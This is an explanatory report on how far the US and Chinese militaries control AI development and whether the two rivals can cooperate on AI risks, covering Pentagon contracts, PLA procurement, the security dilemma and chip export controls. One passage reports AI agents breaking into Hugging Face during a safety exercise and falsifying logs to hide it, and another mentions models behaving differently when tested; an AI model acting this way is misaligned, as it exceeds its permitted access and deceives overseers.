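# Military Control of AI and Collaboration Between Rival States

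## Background: the two parts of the question and the terms it needs

Armed forces have become major customers, funders and directors of advanced artificial intelligence (AI), and rival governments, above all those of the United States and China, have begun to discuss its dangers. At a summit in Washington that ended on 25 September 2026, Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to open a channel for AI incidents, according to the White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Five days later, the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which is to build and supply autonomous and robotic systems across the American forces, as The Korea Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities* (2026) reported. The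 command is still a plan, and Hegseth's memorandum gives his department until 1 October 2027 to establish a path to it, according to The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*.

Cooperation and rivalry coincided again in November. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen and, by the Chinese account, pledged greater cooperation on AI, days after Washington had stepped up its efforts to keep the underlying technology out of China's reach (The Straits Times, *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*).

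This topic raises two questions that people often confuse. The domestic question is whether laws, contracts, budgets and the choice of who runs a laboratory can shape how far the military takes control of AI, or whether the armed forces will take control regardless because AI is so useful in war. The international question is whether rival states can collaborate on the dangers of AI while their armed forces are adopting it. Answering one question does not settle the other. A state can own a weapons programme outright and still sign limits on it with its enemy, as Washington and Moscow did with nuclear missiles. Two states whose armies only buy office software could still refuse to talk.

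### Four degrees of military integration

Military integration here means the degree to which armed forces buy, set the terms of, direct or own AI development, in that rising order.

At the lowest degree of control, the military buys a product that the developer would have built anyway. For example, an army might pay for a commercial chatbot to summarise its maintenance records and get much the same product as an insurance company would.

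At the next level of control, the military sets contract terms. For example, a defence ministry will sign only if the contract allows every lawful use of the model, or only if the developer installs a copy on the ministry's closed network. The developer still decides what to build, but no longer decides alone how customers may use it.

When the military directs, it has a say in what the developer builds next. Project Agincourt, the Pentagon's effort to prepare for the new command, comes close to this. According to Military Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026), the project brings serving operators, engineers and private companies together in rapid development cycles and moves decisions and money closer to frontline units.

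At the top of the scale, the military owns the model, the computers and the laboratory. The closest familiar comparison is nuclear weapons. The US government owns Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, although a contractor runs it.

These degrees are not sharply separated. A customer large enough to keep a firm in business can direct it even if no contract says so, and one company may sell an army an ordinary subscription while building it another system to order. A government can also control AI without its military doing so. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a US-led partnership of allied governments and companies to develop advanced models. Whether that would count as military integration depends on whether defence or civilian ministries held the public share.

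Much of the difficulty comes from AI being dual-use, which means it has both civilian and military uses, as lorries and satellite navigation do. For example, the same model can, without any alteration, find software flaws for a bank that wants to repair them and for an intelligence service that wants to exploit them.

This applies most strongly to frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the most capable level of their time. A model stops being a frontier model once newer ones have surpassed it. Much military AI was never in this category. The software that steers a cheap drone, for example, may be small and built for one task. The two announcements of September 2026 therefore overlap less than they seem to, because the command is mostly about drones and robots, while the worry behind the dialogue is mostly about powerful general systems. Hegseth linked the two subjects,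 however, when he named "superintelligence", along with cheap computing power and commercial manufacturing, as a cause of the spread of low-cost precision weapons.

China calls its policy of drawing civilian firms and universities into military development "military-civil fusion." The term describes the state's aim, so a particular Chinese company could still be anywhere on the scale of integration with the military.

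### Five forms of collaboration

Collaboration covers any joint arrangement between rivals, and the word stretches from a telephone line to a treaty with inspectors.

The most modest form of collaboration is a warning. An incident channel is a standing line through which one government tells another of a serious AI accident or attack. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that a likely reason to use the new US-Chinese line would be an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks on its own) breaking into websites in either country. China's Foreign Ministry said the two governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The channel and the memorandum are both confidence-building measures, which reduce misunderstanding without limiting weapons.

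Rivals can also exchange practices. One government's testers might explain to the other's how they keep an agent under test from reaching the open internet. Each government then chooses which practices to apply in its own work.

Joint research goes further, because the two sides produce new knowledge together. For example, American and Chinese scientists might run one set of experiments on whether a model behaves differently when it detects that it is being tested, and publish a single result. Such work requires the two sides to share people, money and probably computers.

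A shared limit is a promise by both sides not to do something. After the Shenzhen meeting, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026).

A promise of that kind becomes a verified limit when each party can check that the other is keeping it. The standard example is the START treaties, in which the United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, capped their long-range nuclear weapons and sent inspectors to each other's bases to count them. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* uses these treaties as a model for AI because the two sides had little trust in each other and monitored each other intensively.

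Governments do not have to adopt the five forms in a fixed order. Rivals may accept each other's inspectors but refuse to share a laboratory, or let their scientists work together without agreeing to any limits. Some proposals, however, arrange the forms as stages. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) starts with secure lines between officials and exchanges of information, then moves through voluntary commitments and shared research infrastructure to a formal agreement. It also includes early work on verification methods so that they are ready in time for the treaty.

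### Safety, security and who does the talking

AI safety means preventing harm from AI systems that behave in ways their operators did not intend. AI security means protecting AI systems from theft and tampering, and protecting others from their deliberate misuse. If a model deletes a hospital's records while tidying them, that is a safety failure. Security problems include a spy copying the model or a criminal using it to attack the hospital. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution made nearly the same distinction for the incident channel when she told VOA that incidents fall into two groups, accidents or unexpected behaviour during AI research and deliberate attacks using AI.

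The same event can be both a safety failure and a security breach. In 2026, nearly 700 agents built with models from the American developer OpenAI broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, according to a Reuters account cited by VOA. This was a safety failure for OpenAI and a break-in for Hugging Face. A government whose network came under such an attack from abroad might not know for some time whether it was an accident or a deliberate operation, and a prompt message from the other government could matter a good deal. The distinction also affects collaboration because both rivals lose from accidents, but each may see the other as the most likely culprit in theft and sabotage.

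Diplomats call official dialogue between governments Track 1, and unofficial dialogue between scholars, scientists and former officials Track 2. Officials can commit their states but must follow their instructions. Unofficial participants commit nobody, so they can try out ideas that a government would not yet endorse. For instance, Western and Soviet scientists discussed nuclear weapons at the Pugwash conferences from 1957 onwards.

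Scholars of international relations use a related term, "epistemic community", for a network of experts who share knowledge of a field, ways of testing claims, and aims. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) recommends such communities to help adversaries cooperate, and would include military strategists and diplomats as well as scientists. It also suggests that advanced AI models might take part, but acknowledges that researchers have hardly studied the idea.

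Two name changes can confuse readers of documents from 2026. The Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, also known as the Pentagon, the Department of War. It also calls AI "super intelligence", or SI. The White House reported that Xi had agreed to the new term, but Xinhua, China's state news agency, announced "a dialogue on artificial intelligence" in *Urgent* (2026). Researchers generally use "superintelligence" more narrowly, for a hypothetical system far more capable than any human at almost every intellectual task. The draft agreement of 2025 is meant to prevent the "premature creation" of such a system.

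### The security dilemma

In a security dilemma, a step that one state takes to protect itself looks like a threat to its neighbour, which then arms in turn and leaves the first state no safer. The political scientist Robert Jervis gave the idea its best-known treatment. *The Security Dilemma Revisited* credits him with explaining how states with basically compatible goals can still end up in competition and even at war, a process he called a spiral. The new American command shows how a spiral might begin. Hegseth presented it as an answer to a pace of war that the Pentagon's procurement could not match, but a planner in Beijing has to reckon with what thousands of autonomous weapons could do, whatever reason Washington gives for building them. The dilemma also applies to research. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* acknowledges that adversaries could feel threatened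 by advanced AI development that might one day endanger their security, sovereignty or regime.

The security dilemma is more severe in some situations than in others, and *Cooperation under the security dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) explains why in two ways. One uses the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each choose between restraint and arming. A player does best by arming while the other holds back, and worst by holding back while the other arms. In a single round, arming is the better choice whatever the other player does, so both arm and end up worse off than if neither had. But states interact repeatedly, and the stakes can change. Jervis concluded that cooperation is more likely when a state loses little by being cheated and gains little by cheating, when mutual restraint brings large benefits and mutual arming does great harm, and when each state expects the other to cooperate.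 A shared fear of AI accidents therefore makes cooperation more likely, because states expect more harm from an unrestrained race. A belief that a few months' lead will decide everything makes it less likely.

Jervis's other approach looks at the weapons. He asked whether attack or defence has the advantage, and whether a defensive posture looks different from an offensive one. The two variables give four possible worlds:

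| | Offensive and defensive postures look alike | Offensive and defensive postures look different |
|---|---|---|
| Attack has the advantage | The most dangerous world: every state must fear the worst and strike or arm early | A peaceful state can show its intentions by what it buys, though an aggressor may still attack |
| Defence has the advantage | States alarm one another, but each needs less to feel safe | The safest world |

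Geography and technology influence which of the table's four cases applies to a pair of rivals. Where AI belongs in the table is far from settled and depends a good deal on how dual-use it proves in practice.

Rosato (2026), in *Competition Under the Security Dilemma*, argues that great powers are always under the dilemma and that it almost invariably drives them to compete for the means to security. His argument rests on structural realism, a school that explains state behaviour by the absence of any authority above states. If he is right, there is little room for institutional design between Washington and Beijing. Jervis's version leaves more room, depending on the weapons and the stakes.

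### Four positions and where they part

One camp holds that militaries will inevitably integrate AI and that it is sensible to stay ahead. Trump expressed the second of these views after the September summit, when he told reporters, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," according to CBS News. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) finds that Vice President JD Vance, in speeches, and American AI companies, in submissions to their government, similarly frame AI as a national-security race.

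Others want civilian institutions, such as universities and public testing bodies, to handle safety cooperation between rival states, so that it can continue whatever the armed forces are doing. Some want the armed forces themselves to agree on safeguards, arguing that militaries will operate the most dangerous systems. Still others expect restraint only from limits that each side can check, or from credible mutual threats, such as to sabotage a rival's AI project if it goes too far.

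Some people combine these views. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, for example, proposes to keep denying China the best AI chips while making the allied partnership the main site for arms-control-style monitoring. Still, the positions differ on four points, which account for most of the disagreement.

1. Does institutional choice change how far the military shapes a technology? Anyone who thinks the armed forces will take hold of AI regardless has little reason to fight over contracts and statutes. The case for civilian institutions collapses unless such choices matter.
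2. Can outsiders tell military AI from civilian AI, and inspect it? Verified limits on military uses depend on this, and so does any civilian exchange that promises to keep weapons work out of the room.
3. Does sharing safety knowledge strengthen a rival's military? A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably may also make it a more dependable weapon. The dispute is over how much safety knowledge is of that sort, and whether rivals can share the rest separately.
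4. What have the United States and China actually agreed, and do such agreements hold? Safeguards between armed forces are worth having only if they survive a crisis. Advocates of verification doubt that unchecked promises will, and those who put the American lead first doubt that Beijing would keep them even in quiet times.

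## How closely armed forces and AI developers are tied in the United States and China

The American and Chinese armed forces both buy AI from private companies. In the United States, private developers built the most capable models for the commercial market, and the Pentagon approached them as a customer. China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), have long relied on state-owned defence groups but now also turn to private firms.

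### The Pentagon as a customer

On 14 July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) announced contracts with four American developers of frontier models: Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The government may spend up to $200 million on each contract, but this ceiling does not show how much each company has received.

Three large developers had already loosened their rules against military work. In January 2024 OpenAI removed a ban on "military and warfare" uses from its usage policy but kept a ban on using its tools to develop weapons. Meta had barred military use of its Llama models, but in November 2024 it made an exception for US agencies and contractors working on national security. In February 2025 Google dropped a pledge not to build AI for weapons. It had made the pledge in 2018 after employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme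 for analysing drone footage. These changes came eleven months to two years before the Pentagon made unrestricted terms a condition of business, so the Pentagon's demand cannot have caused them.

The Pentagon buys some AI products in their ordinary commercial form. In December 2025 it opened GenAI.mil, a portal that gives its staff access to chatbots. Google's Gemini was the first one available, and on 31 August 2026 the department announced that it had added xAI's Grok and OpenAI's ChatGPT, as Vincent reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (2026). The Pentagon said users were cutting many tasks "from months to days".

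An army may use an ordinary AI product heavily even if it has very little control over the developer. Anthropic's Claude was among the few models available on classified networks, mostly through a platform made by the data company Palantir. American forces used it during the Iran conflict and in the operation against the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro, according to TechSpot's *The Pentagon just signed AI deals with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, and Nvidia* (2026).

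### From buying to setting terms

The Pentagon set stricter terms for AI developers in January 2026. In an AI strategy for the Department of War (2026), Hegseth ordered officials to write "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services within 180 days, or by 8 July. He also told the department to use models free from any developer's policy that might limit lawful military applications.

A developer's usage policy can forbid uses that the law allows, such as a particular kind of surveillance, and a customer who has accepted the policy must comply. Under "any lawful use" terms, the military is limited only by the law and its own internal rules, which it can rewrite. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, Trump ordered the department to update its directive on autonomy in weapons within 90 days and to review it every year.

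The remaining protection therefore depends on how well the law covers AI. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the law has gaps, for example by permitting mass surveillance through data sets that anyone can buy, according to The Decoder's *Eight tech giants sign Pentagon deals to build an "AI-first fighting force"*. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms and is fighting the consequences in court.

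Besides contracts, Hegseth's strategy covers seven priority projects, one of which is to develop AI agents for managing battles, from planning a campaign to carrying out the "kill chain" (the steps from finding a target to striking it). A "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly can waive any requirement not set by statute. AI safety researchers study failures of alignment, the match between what a system does and what its operators intend. Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

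The strategy also ties the military to companies' release schedules. Hegseth wants the newest models in service within 30 days of their public release and made this a primary criterion for buying them. He plans to draw on the hundreds of billions of dollars private investors are putting into AI. Under this approach, the military follows commercial developers at the frontier, even if it sets strict terms for them.

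On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with seven companies to run AI on its classified networks: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Reflection, a start-up that had not yet released a model. The agreements are for "lawful operational use", and the department did not immediately answer a question about the money involved, Noury reported in *Pentagon freezes out Anthropic as it signs deals with AI rivals* (2026). *Pentagon Signs Agreements With 8 Companies for Classified AI Deployment* (Edwards, 2026) lists the software company Oracle as the eighth.

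Some of these companies say they kept limits. OpenAI says it rules out mass surveillance at home, autonomous weapons and automated high-risk decisions. The Decoder reported that legal experts doubt such commitments mean much unless the contract spells them out. Newsmax's *Pentagon Makes Deals With 7 Tech Firms for AI on Classified Systems* (2026) cites an unnamed person familiar with one company's agreement, who said it calls for human oversight of missions in which AI acts autonomously or semi-autonomously, and for AI to be used in ways consistent with constitutional rights. The clause on constitutional rights may add little, because the Constitution already binds the military. How much the oversight clause matters depends on whether "oversight" means approving each strike or only monitoring the system.

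Trump's June memorandum also requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable or degrade an AI system on which American forces depend, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. A developer that discovered a dangerous fault in such a system would need the government's approval for any substantial repair. Agencies must, as far as the law allows, end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the policy, although they can grant exceptions for up to a year.

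The memorandum also brings the government closer to the laboratories. Within 120 days, the defence, energy and intelligence chiefs were to form partnerships with willing companies to protect the companies' most advanced technology. These could include vetting staff, guarding data centres and doing joint security research. Such help makes it harder for a rival to steal the technology, but it also gives security agencies a role inside companies that may have no military contract.

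### Signs of direction

American officials have also begun to ask for changes in the models. Developers train their models to refuse certain requests, and a commercial chatbot may decline to calculate how much explosive would bring down a bridge, a normal question for a military engineer. The Pentagon wanted a tool from OpenAI with "minimal refusal rates", as Biddle reported in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026), using records that The Intercept obtained through a freedom-of-information lawsuit. A developer has to train or configure its model differently to meet such a request, though the request alone does not show what OpenAI delivered.

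By September 2026, US defense officials were describing early deployments of "military-tuned" frontier models, according to Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026). Tuning usually means training a finished model further on selected examples. This lets the customer shape how the model behaves, while the developer still decides what general model to build next. The Defense Department also expected to have all its classified work off Anthropic's models by October, about seven months after declaring the company a supply-chain risk, so it can apparently replace a leading developer, but not quickly.

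### The Autonomous Warfare Command and Project Meridian

The Pentagon has gone further towards directing work on drones and robots. American combatant commands normally fight with forces that the Army, Navy and other services recruit, train and equip. Hegseth wants a four-star officer to lead the Autonomous Warfare Command, which would have its own staff, budget and authority to buy equipment. It would also combine forces from the services for the regional commanders.

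Trump can create the command himself, provided he notifies Congress within 60 days, but the Senate must confirm its commander, according to The National Law Review. The command's budget and buying power require an act of Congress, according to Military Times' *US Army to stand up command for unmanned and autonomous warfare* (2026), though The National Law Review said only that they may. Congress gave Special Operations Command a similar arrangement in 1987. In early October 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee's version of the annual defence bill already included a robotic and autonomous systems command with its own budget line but weaker buying powers.

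Work is going ahead before the law is in place. The Pentagon's office for unmanned systems, which leads Project Agincourt, already coordinates spending on autonomy and is designing a new way to buy it. The day after Hegseth's speech, Acting Army Secretary Adam Telle ordered a separate Army command for autonomous systems and told officials to prioritize fielding several kinds, including autonomous artillery and combat vehicles, by fiscal year 2028. When Defense News asked how the Army's command would relate to Hegseth's, a spokesman had nothing to add. These offices decide which machines companies build and how soon.

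Industry also influences the military. In the same speech, Hegseth announced Project Meridian, a study of future warfare led by SpaceX head Elon Musk, Anduril founder Palmer Luckey and former House Speaker Newt Gingrich. SpaceX launches the country's national-security satellites and is one of the companies with a classified-network agreement. Demarest reported in *Musk returns to Trump world for Pentagon war study* (2026) that Anduril sells the Pentagon jammers, interceptors, rocket motors and robotic aircraft that fly alongside crewed ones.

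The group is to report by 28 January 2027 on gaps in American capabilities and ways to fill them, according to the trade publication MeriTalk. Two of its three leaders run or founded companies that could be paid to fill those gaps. Turse (2026) argued in *Pete Hegseth's Military of the Future* that Hegseth was inviting conflicts of interest. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, who will help run the project, has said he would like to see "five more Andurils and Palantirs and SpaceXs".

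### Military-civil fusion and "intelligentised" warfare

China's leaders have tried to join their civilian and military industries for almost half a century, at first to help the civilian economy and later to help the military. In 1978 Deng Xiaoping encouraged state-owned arms makers to produce civilian goods to support the economy and make their factories more efficient. Hu Jintao introduced military-civil fusion in 2007, and Xi made it a pillar of his defence policy. The policy aims to bring civilian technology to the PLA and to make the old defence groups compete for orders. Beijing now uses the phrase less often in public, though its aims appear unchanged, according to *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025), a study for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University.

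The PLA has a practical reason to court commercial AI firms, because China's state-owned defence groups have struggled to develop the technology it wants. Chinese strategists describe the PLA's modernisation in three steps. Mechanisation brought in advanced machinery, "informatisation" connected forces through networks and data, and "intelligentisation" adds AI and other emerging technologies. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) links the last step to a doctrine of paralysing an enemy by striking the sensors, communications and command posts that connect its forces. AI would help to find those weak points and speed up decisions. The PLA also hopes that software advising commanders will make up for weaknesses it sees in its officers.

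### What Chinese procurement records show

The best public evidence of whether military-civil fusion works comes from the PLA's own contract award notices. McFaul and colleagues collected 2,857 of these notices for AI-related contracts, published in 2023 and 2024. They found them with keyword searches and a language model, used further models to extract the winners, bids and prices, and checked a sample by hand. The researchers found that 1,560 organisations had won at least one contract. They then looked closely at the 338 that had won two or more, crediting a subsidiary's contracts to its parent company where they could identify it.

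Companies that reported no state ownership made up 243 (72 per cent) of those 338. The study calls them "nontraditional vendors". They won 764 contracts, more than either the state-owned enterprises or the research institutions.

Private firms have entered the market in large numbers but have not displaced the old suppliers. In contracts whose notices gave a price, state-owned enterprises won $242.9 million, nontraditional vendors $100.8 million and research institutions $43.4 million. The average contract was worth about $747,000 to a state-owned firm and $170,000 to a nontraditional one. Eleven of the fifteen most frequent winners were state-owned enterprises or research bodies with defence ties.

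The 72 per cent share is also less reliable than it looks, because it relies on companies' descriptions of themselves. iFlytek Digital, the most successful nontraditional vendor, with 20 contracts, used to be a subsidiary of iFlytek, a speech-recognition company with a large role in Chinese state surveillance. iFlytek reportedly sold its stake in 2021, but the ultimate beneficiaries of the new ownership were iFlytek executives. McFaul and colleagues think many of these vendors almost certainly have informal or hidden ties to the state. On the other hand, the figure leaves out more than a thousand organisations that won only one contract, and private firms may be more common among them.

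A larger doubt concerns classified purchases, which the PLA does not publish. The notices with prices add up to $535.5 million over two years, while China's military spends several hundred billion dollars a year. State-owned groups may completely dominate the most important programmes, or private firms may have some of that work too, since a company can gain access to invitation-only contracts by doing well on public ones. The researchers also could not say whether military-civil fusion had caused the spread of private suppliers.

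Probasco and colleagues studied an earlier stage of procurement, using more than 9,000 requests, also from 2023 and 2024, in which the PLA described what it wanted. Many were surprisingly explicit about sensitive capabilities, which the researchers interpret as an attempt to reach commercial firms that had never worked for the military. Most budgets were small and deadlines were often only three to six months, which suggests that the PLA was seeking prototypes and experiments. One request sought a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Another sought software to predict how events around the world would unfold.

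The requests show what the PLA wants, which it may never receive. None was for a major weapons system. Outsiders also cannot easily check the researchers' interpretation, because the documents are no longer online and the study does not cite them individually.

### Commercial models in the PLA

The Chinese evidence is thinner for frontier models. Probasco and colleagues report that the PLA is using Chinese large language models trained on American chips. 100 Trust, a private company from Taiyuan with clearance for classified projects, has won some of the PLA's largest contracts for building DeepSeek's models into military systems.

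Such a contract does not show that DeepSeek itself works for the PLA. The company publishes the weights of its models, which are the numbers a model learns in training and needs to run. Anyone can download them, so a contractor can install a DeepSeek model on a closed military network without the developer's help or knowledge. An army can therefore depend heavily on a model while having no relationship with the company that made it, a case the four degrees do not capture.

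The Pentagon also sees the appeal of models that customers can inspect and modify. Nvidia's agreement covers its Nemotron models, which allow this, and Michael has called American models of this kind a priority. They also fit Trump's June memorandum, because a company cannot remotely switch off a copy that the military runs on its own computers.

### Placing the two countries on the scale

The American military has reached the second degree with frontier developers and now largely sets the terms of its dealings with them. It has taken a first step into the third degree by having models tuned for its purposes, and it already directs much of the work on autonomous weapons. The fourth degree has so far only been authorized, by a Trump memorandum that allows agencies to develop AI internally where security or the mission rules out a commercial product. Hegseth's strategy came with a classified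 annex and Trump ordered another, so a government-owned frontier project could be under way without the public knowing.

Chinese developers span the whole scale. The top includes groups such as the China Electronics Technology Group Corporation, which won 90 of the contracts in the CSET study and oversees dozens of research institutes. These groups belong to the state rather than the PLA, but the difference may be slight for an institute that mainly designs military electronics. Private vendors sell finished products or build small systems to the PLA's specification, so they range from the first degree to the third. DeepSeek and China's other leading developers are the hardest to place, because procurement notices do not show whether a developer could refuse to work with the PLA.

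The comparison is uneven because different information is missing for each country. Outsiders know the main terms of the Pentagon's deals with frontier developers but little about how much it pays them. For China, they know the prices of many small contracts but almost nothing about the terms. Both CSET data sets end in December 2024, a month before DeepSeek released R1, the model that made it famous.

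## The view that military integration is unavoidable and staying ahead comes first

The Pentagon and the PLA both bought AI without waiting for international rules, and one school of thought holds that they had little choice. According to this view, AI is so useful in war that rivals will overtake any state that holds back. Soldiers and civilians use the same models and chips, so neither laws nor the wishes of AI laboratories can stop the armed forces from using AI for long. Proponents conclude that a state should stay ahead and talk to its rival mainly about emergencies.

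Trump made this argument in a CBS interview released on 8 November 2026, saying, "If we don't have it, China's going to have it" (Financial Express, *'China has no guardrails'*). He was open to safeguards, provided they did not leave the United States in "a deep second position". Eleven days later, he told the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI (Anews, *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China*, 2026). Bessent had already said that America's "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead (Seth, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*, 2026).

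Trump also told CBS, wrongly, that China has no guardrails. Over the summer his own administration came to accept a loose framework for releasing the most advanced models, and China already had a similar process, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI crisis heightens the stakes of Xi’s visit to Washington* (2026). The case for staying ahead rests on what AI could do for an army, so it does not depend on Trump's claim.

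### How large the military advantage might be

The best-known written version of the argument is *Situational Awareness*, an essay series that Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published in June 2024. He thought it plausible that by 2027 AI systems would be able to do the work of an AI researcher. Companies could then run vast numbers of them and make perhaps a decade of AI progress in a year. The resulting systems would speed up weapons research in the same way.

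Aschenbrenner argued that a lead of a year or two in superintelligence could be as decisive as the American-led coalition's technological advantage in the Gulf War of 1991. With better sensors, stealth aircraft and guided bombs, the coalition destroyed a large and experienced Iraqi army with few losses of its own. He suggested that a lead in superintelligence might even let a country disable an enemy's nuclear forces before they could fire.

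Part of this forecast has since become more believable. Anthropic and OpenAI are beginning to use their most advanced models to train the next ones. The Los Angeles Times reported that researchers and industry experts believe the first company to master this could pull too far ahead for others to catch up.

The military part remains conjecture. A better missile still has to be manufactured and tested, and crews have to be trained to use it. Designing the missile faster does not by itself speed up any of these steps. Nuclear-armed submarines are hard to find underwater, and more intelligent AI may or may not change that.

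But even a defence planner who is unsure that Aschenbrenner was right will want to insure against a rival gaining this kind of advantage if she thinks there is a one-in-ten chance of it, because the possible loss is so great. Smaller advantages are also a reason to stay ahead. An army that finds targets in minutes will usually beat one that takes hours, even if neither has anything like superintelligence.

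The last step in the argument is that AI is dual-use, so a government that wanted to keep its army away from AI would have to keep it away from products that any bank or hospital can buy. Laboratories can do little to prevent military use once they publish a model's weights, as the PLA's contractors showed when they installed DeepSeek's models on military networks.

### Adoption and direction are different claims

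The argument so far gives strong reason to expect that armed forces will adopt AI, but it has much less bearing on whether they will direct or own its development. For example, American forces relied on Claude in combat operations without deciding what Anthropic built next.

Commercial demand can make military direction less necessary. Private investors already pay for the frontier models that Hegseth wants, so a government that wants them quickly may do better to buy the best one than to run the laboratory. Someone who puts the American lead first can therefore still oppose a military takeover of the laboratories because they think generals would slow them down.

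Aschenbrenner drew the opposite conclusion. He expected the US government to be running some form of national AI project by 2027 or 2028, because he thought no state would leave such a powerful weapon to a start-up, and that start-ups could not protect it from foreign spies. The government had not publicly created such a project by November 2026, though Trump's June memorandum had offered security agencies a role in protecting the laboratories.

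His reasoning depends on AI giving a decisive advantage, but the case for adoption does not. If AI improves armies gradually, as computers did, governments have good reason to buy it and little need to own it. Ownership becomes much more likely if AI could give a state control over every rival. Even then, a civilian ministry could be the owner, and the historical evidence is mixed on how much the choice between civilian and military ownership matters.

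### Why this view keeps collaboration narrow

People who hold this view usually accept warning lines. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent defended the new dialogue with China and said the two governments expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. He also said they should "harbor no illusions" about their differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He did not commit to limiting the pace of development, as The Yeshiva World's *NO ILLUSIONS* noted.

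Part of the objection to going further is that shared knowledge may narrow the gap. A developer who uses a testing method to expose a model's weaknesses also learns what to fix. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) replied in a July analysis that the trade-off depends on the technique. If a technique makes a model 25 per cent safer and only 2 per cent more capable, it argued, the United States should probably want even its adversaries to adopt it. Those figures are hypothetical, and nobody can yet measure safety on a single scale.

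Another objection is that an agreement would constrain the United States more than China. American companies work under courts, a free press and a Congress that can summon their executives, so an American violation would be hard to hide for long. China's government faces much weaker checks. Sceptics of arms control cite the precedent of biological weapons. The United States gave up its programme in 1969, and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning such weapons in 1972 and then secretly expanded its own programme. According to the Los Angeles Times, top American officials doubted before the September summit that anyone could credibly enforce or verify an AI agreement, and some of Trump's team questioned whether to negotiate at all.

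Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, has made the most careful case for combining talks with pressure. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, written before one of the Trump-Xi summits, he predicted that Beijing "will not negotiate in good faith on AI safety". He recommended a narrow dialogue and the tightest possible export controls, which he considered the only way to change Beijing's calculations.

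The 2024 talks in Geneva, the first between the American and Chinese governments on AI, lend him some support. According to a May analysis by the Carnegie Endowment (2026), the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese sent foreign-policy specialists who wanted relief from export controls. Anyone who fears a trap will see this as a Chinese attempt to trade safety promises, which are easy to make and hard to check, for chips China can use at once.

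McGuire does not rule out a larger agreement later. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* quotes him as accepting "modest constraints on U.S. AI capabilities" in return for some on China's. But VOA reported that he told a panel in the autumn that China is still close enough to the United States to believe it can catch up. A government that expects to catch up has little reason to accept limits now, so on his reasoning serious bargaining has to wait until pressure has widened the gap.

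### Export controls as the main instrument

Washington exerts this pressure mainly through computer chips. Developers need thousands of advanced processors to train a frontier model, only a few companies in the world can make them, and governments can count and track them far more easily than ideas. The US Commerce Department first restricted their sale to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. Its Bureau of Industry and Security described the targeted chips as "critical for military advantage". Because military and civilian developers use the same chips, the controls also affect Chinese companies building civilian products such as shopping assistants.

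The controls barred Chinese companies from buying the best chips, but apparently let them rent time on those chips in other countries. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips as their data centres served Chinese customers, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

On 16 November 2026, the bureau released a rule to close this route. It was due to be published and take effect three days later, the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the centre will give a company headquartered in China more than a set amount of computing power. The rule also covers companies from about twenty other countries under American arms embargoes, and the subsidiaries of all these firms. Chips already installed abroad can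 fall under the rule if their owner begins to rent them to such a customer (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026).

The rule's limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance". The bureau calculates a chip's score by multiplying the trillions of operations it can perform per second by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 can perform about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so it scores roughly 15,800. The limit equals about 750 H100s, and The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives the same figure. DeepSeek reported using 2,048 chips of similar speed to train V3, released in December 2024. A Chinese company can therefore still rent enough chips for experiments or a modest service, but not enough at one site to repeat even that training run in the same time.

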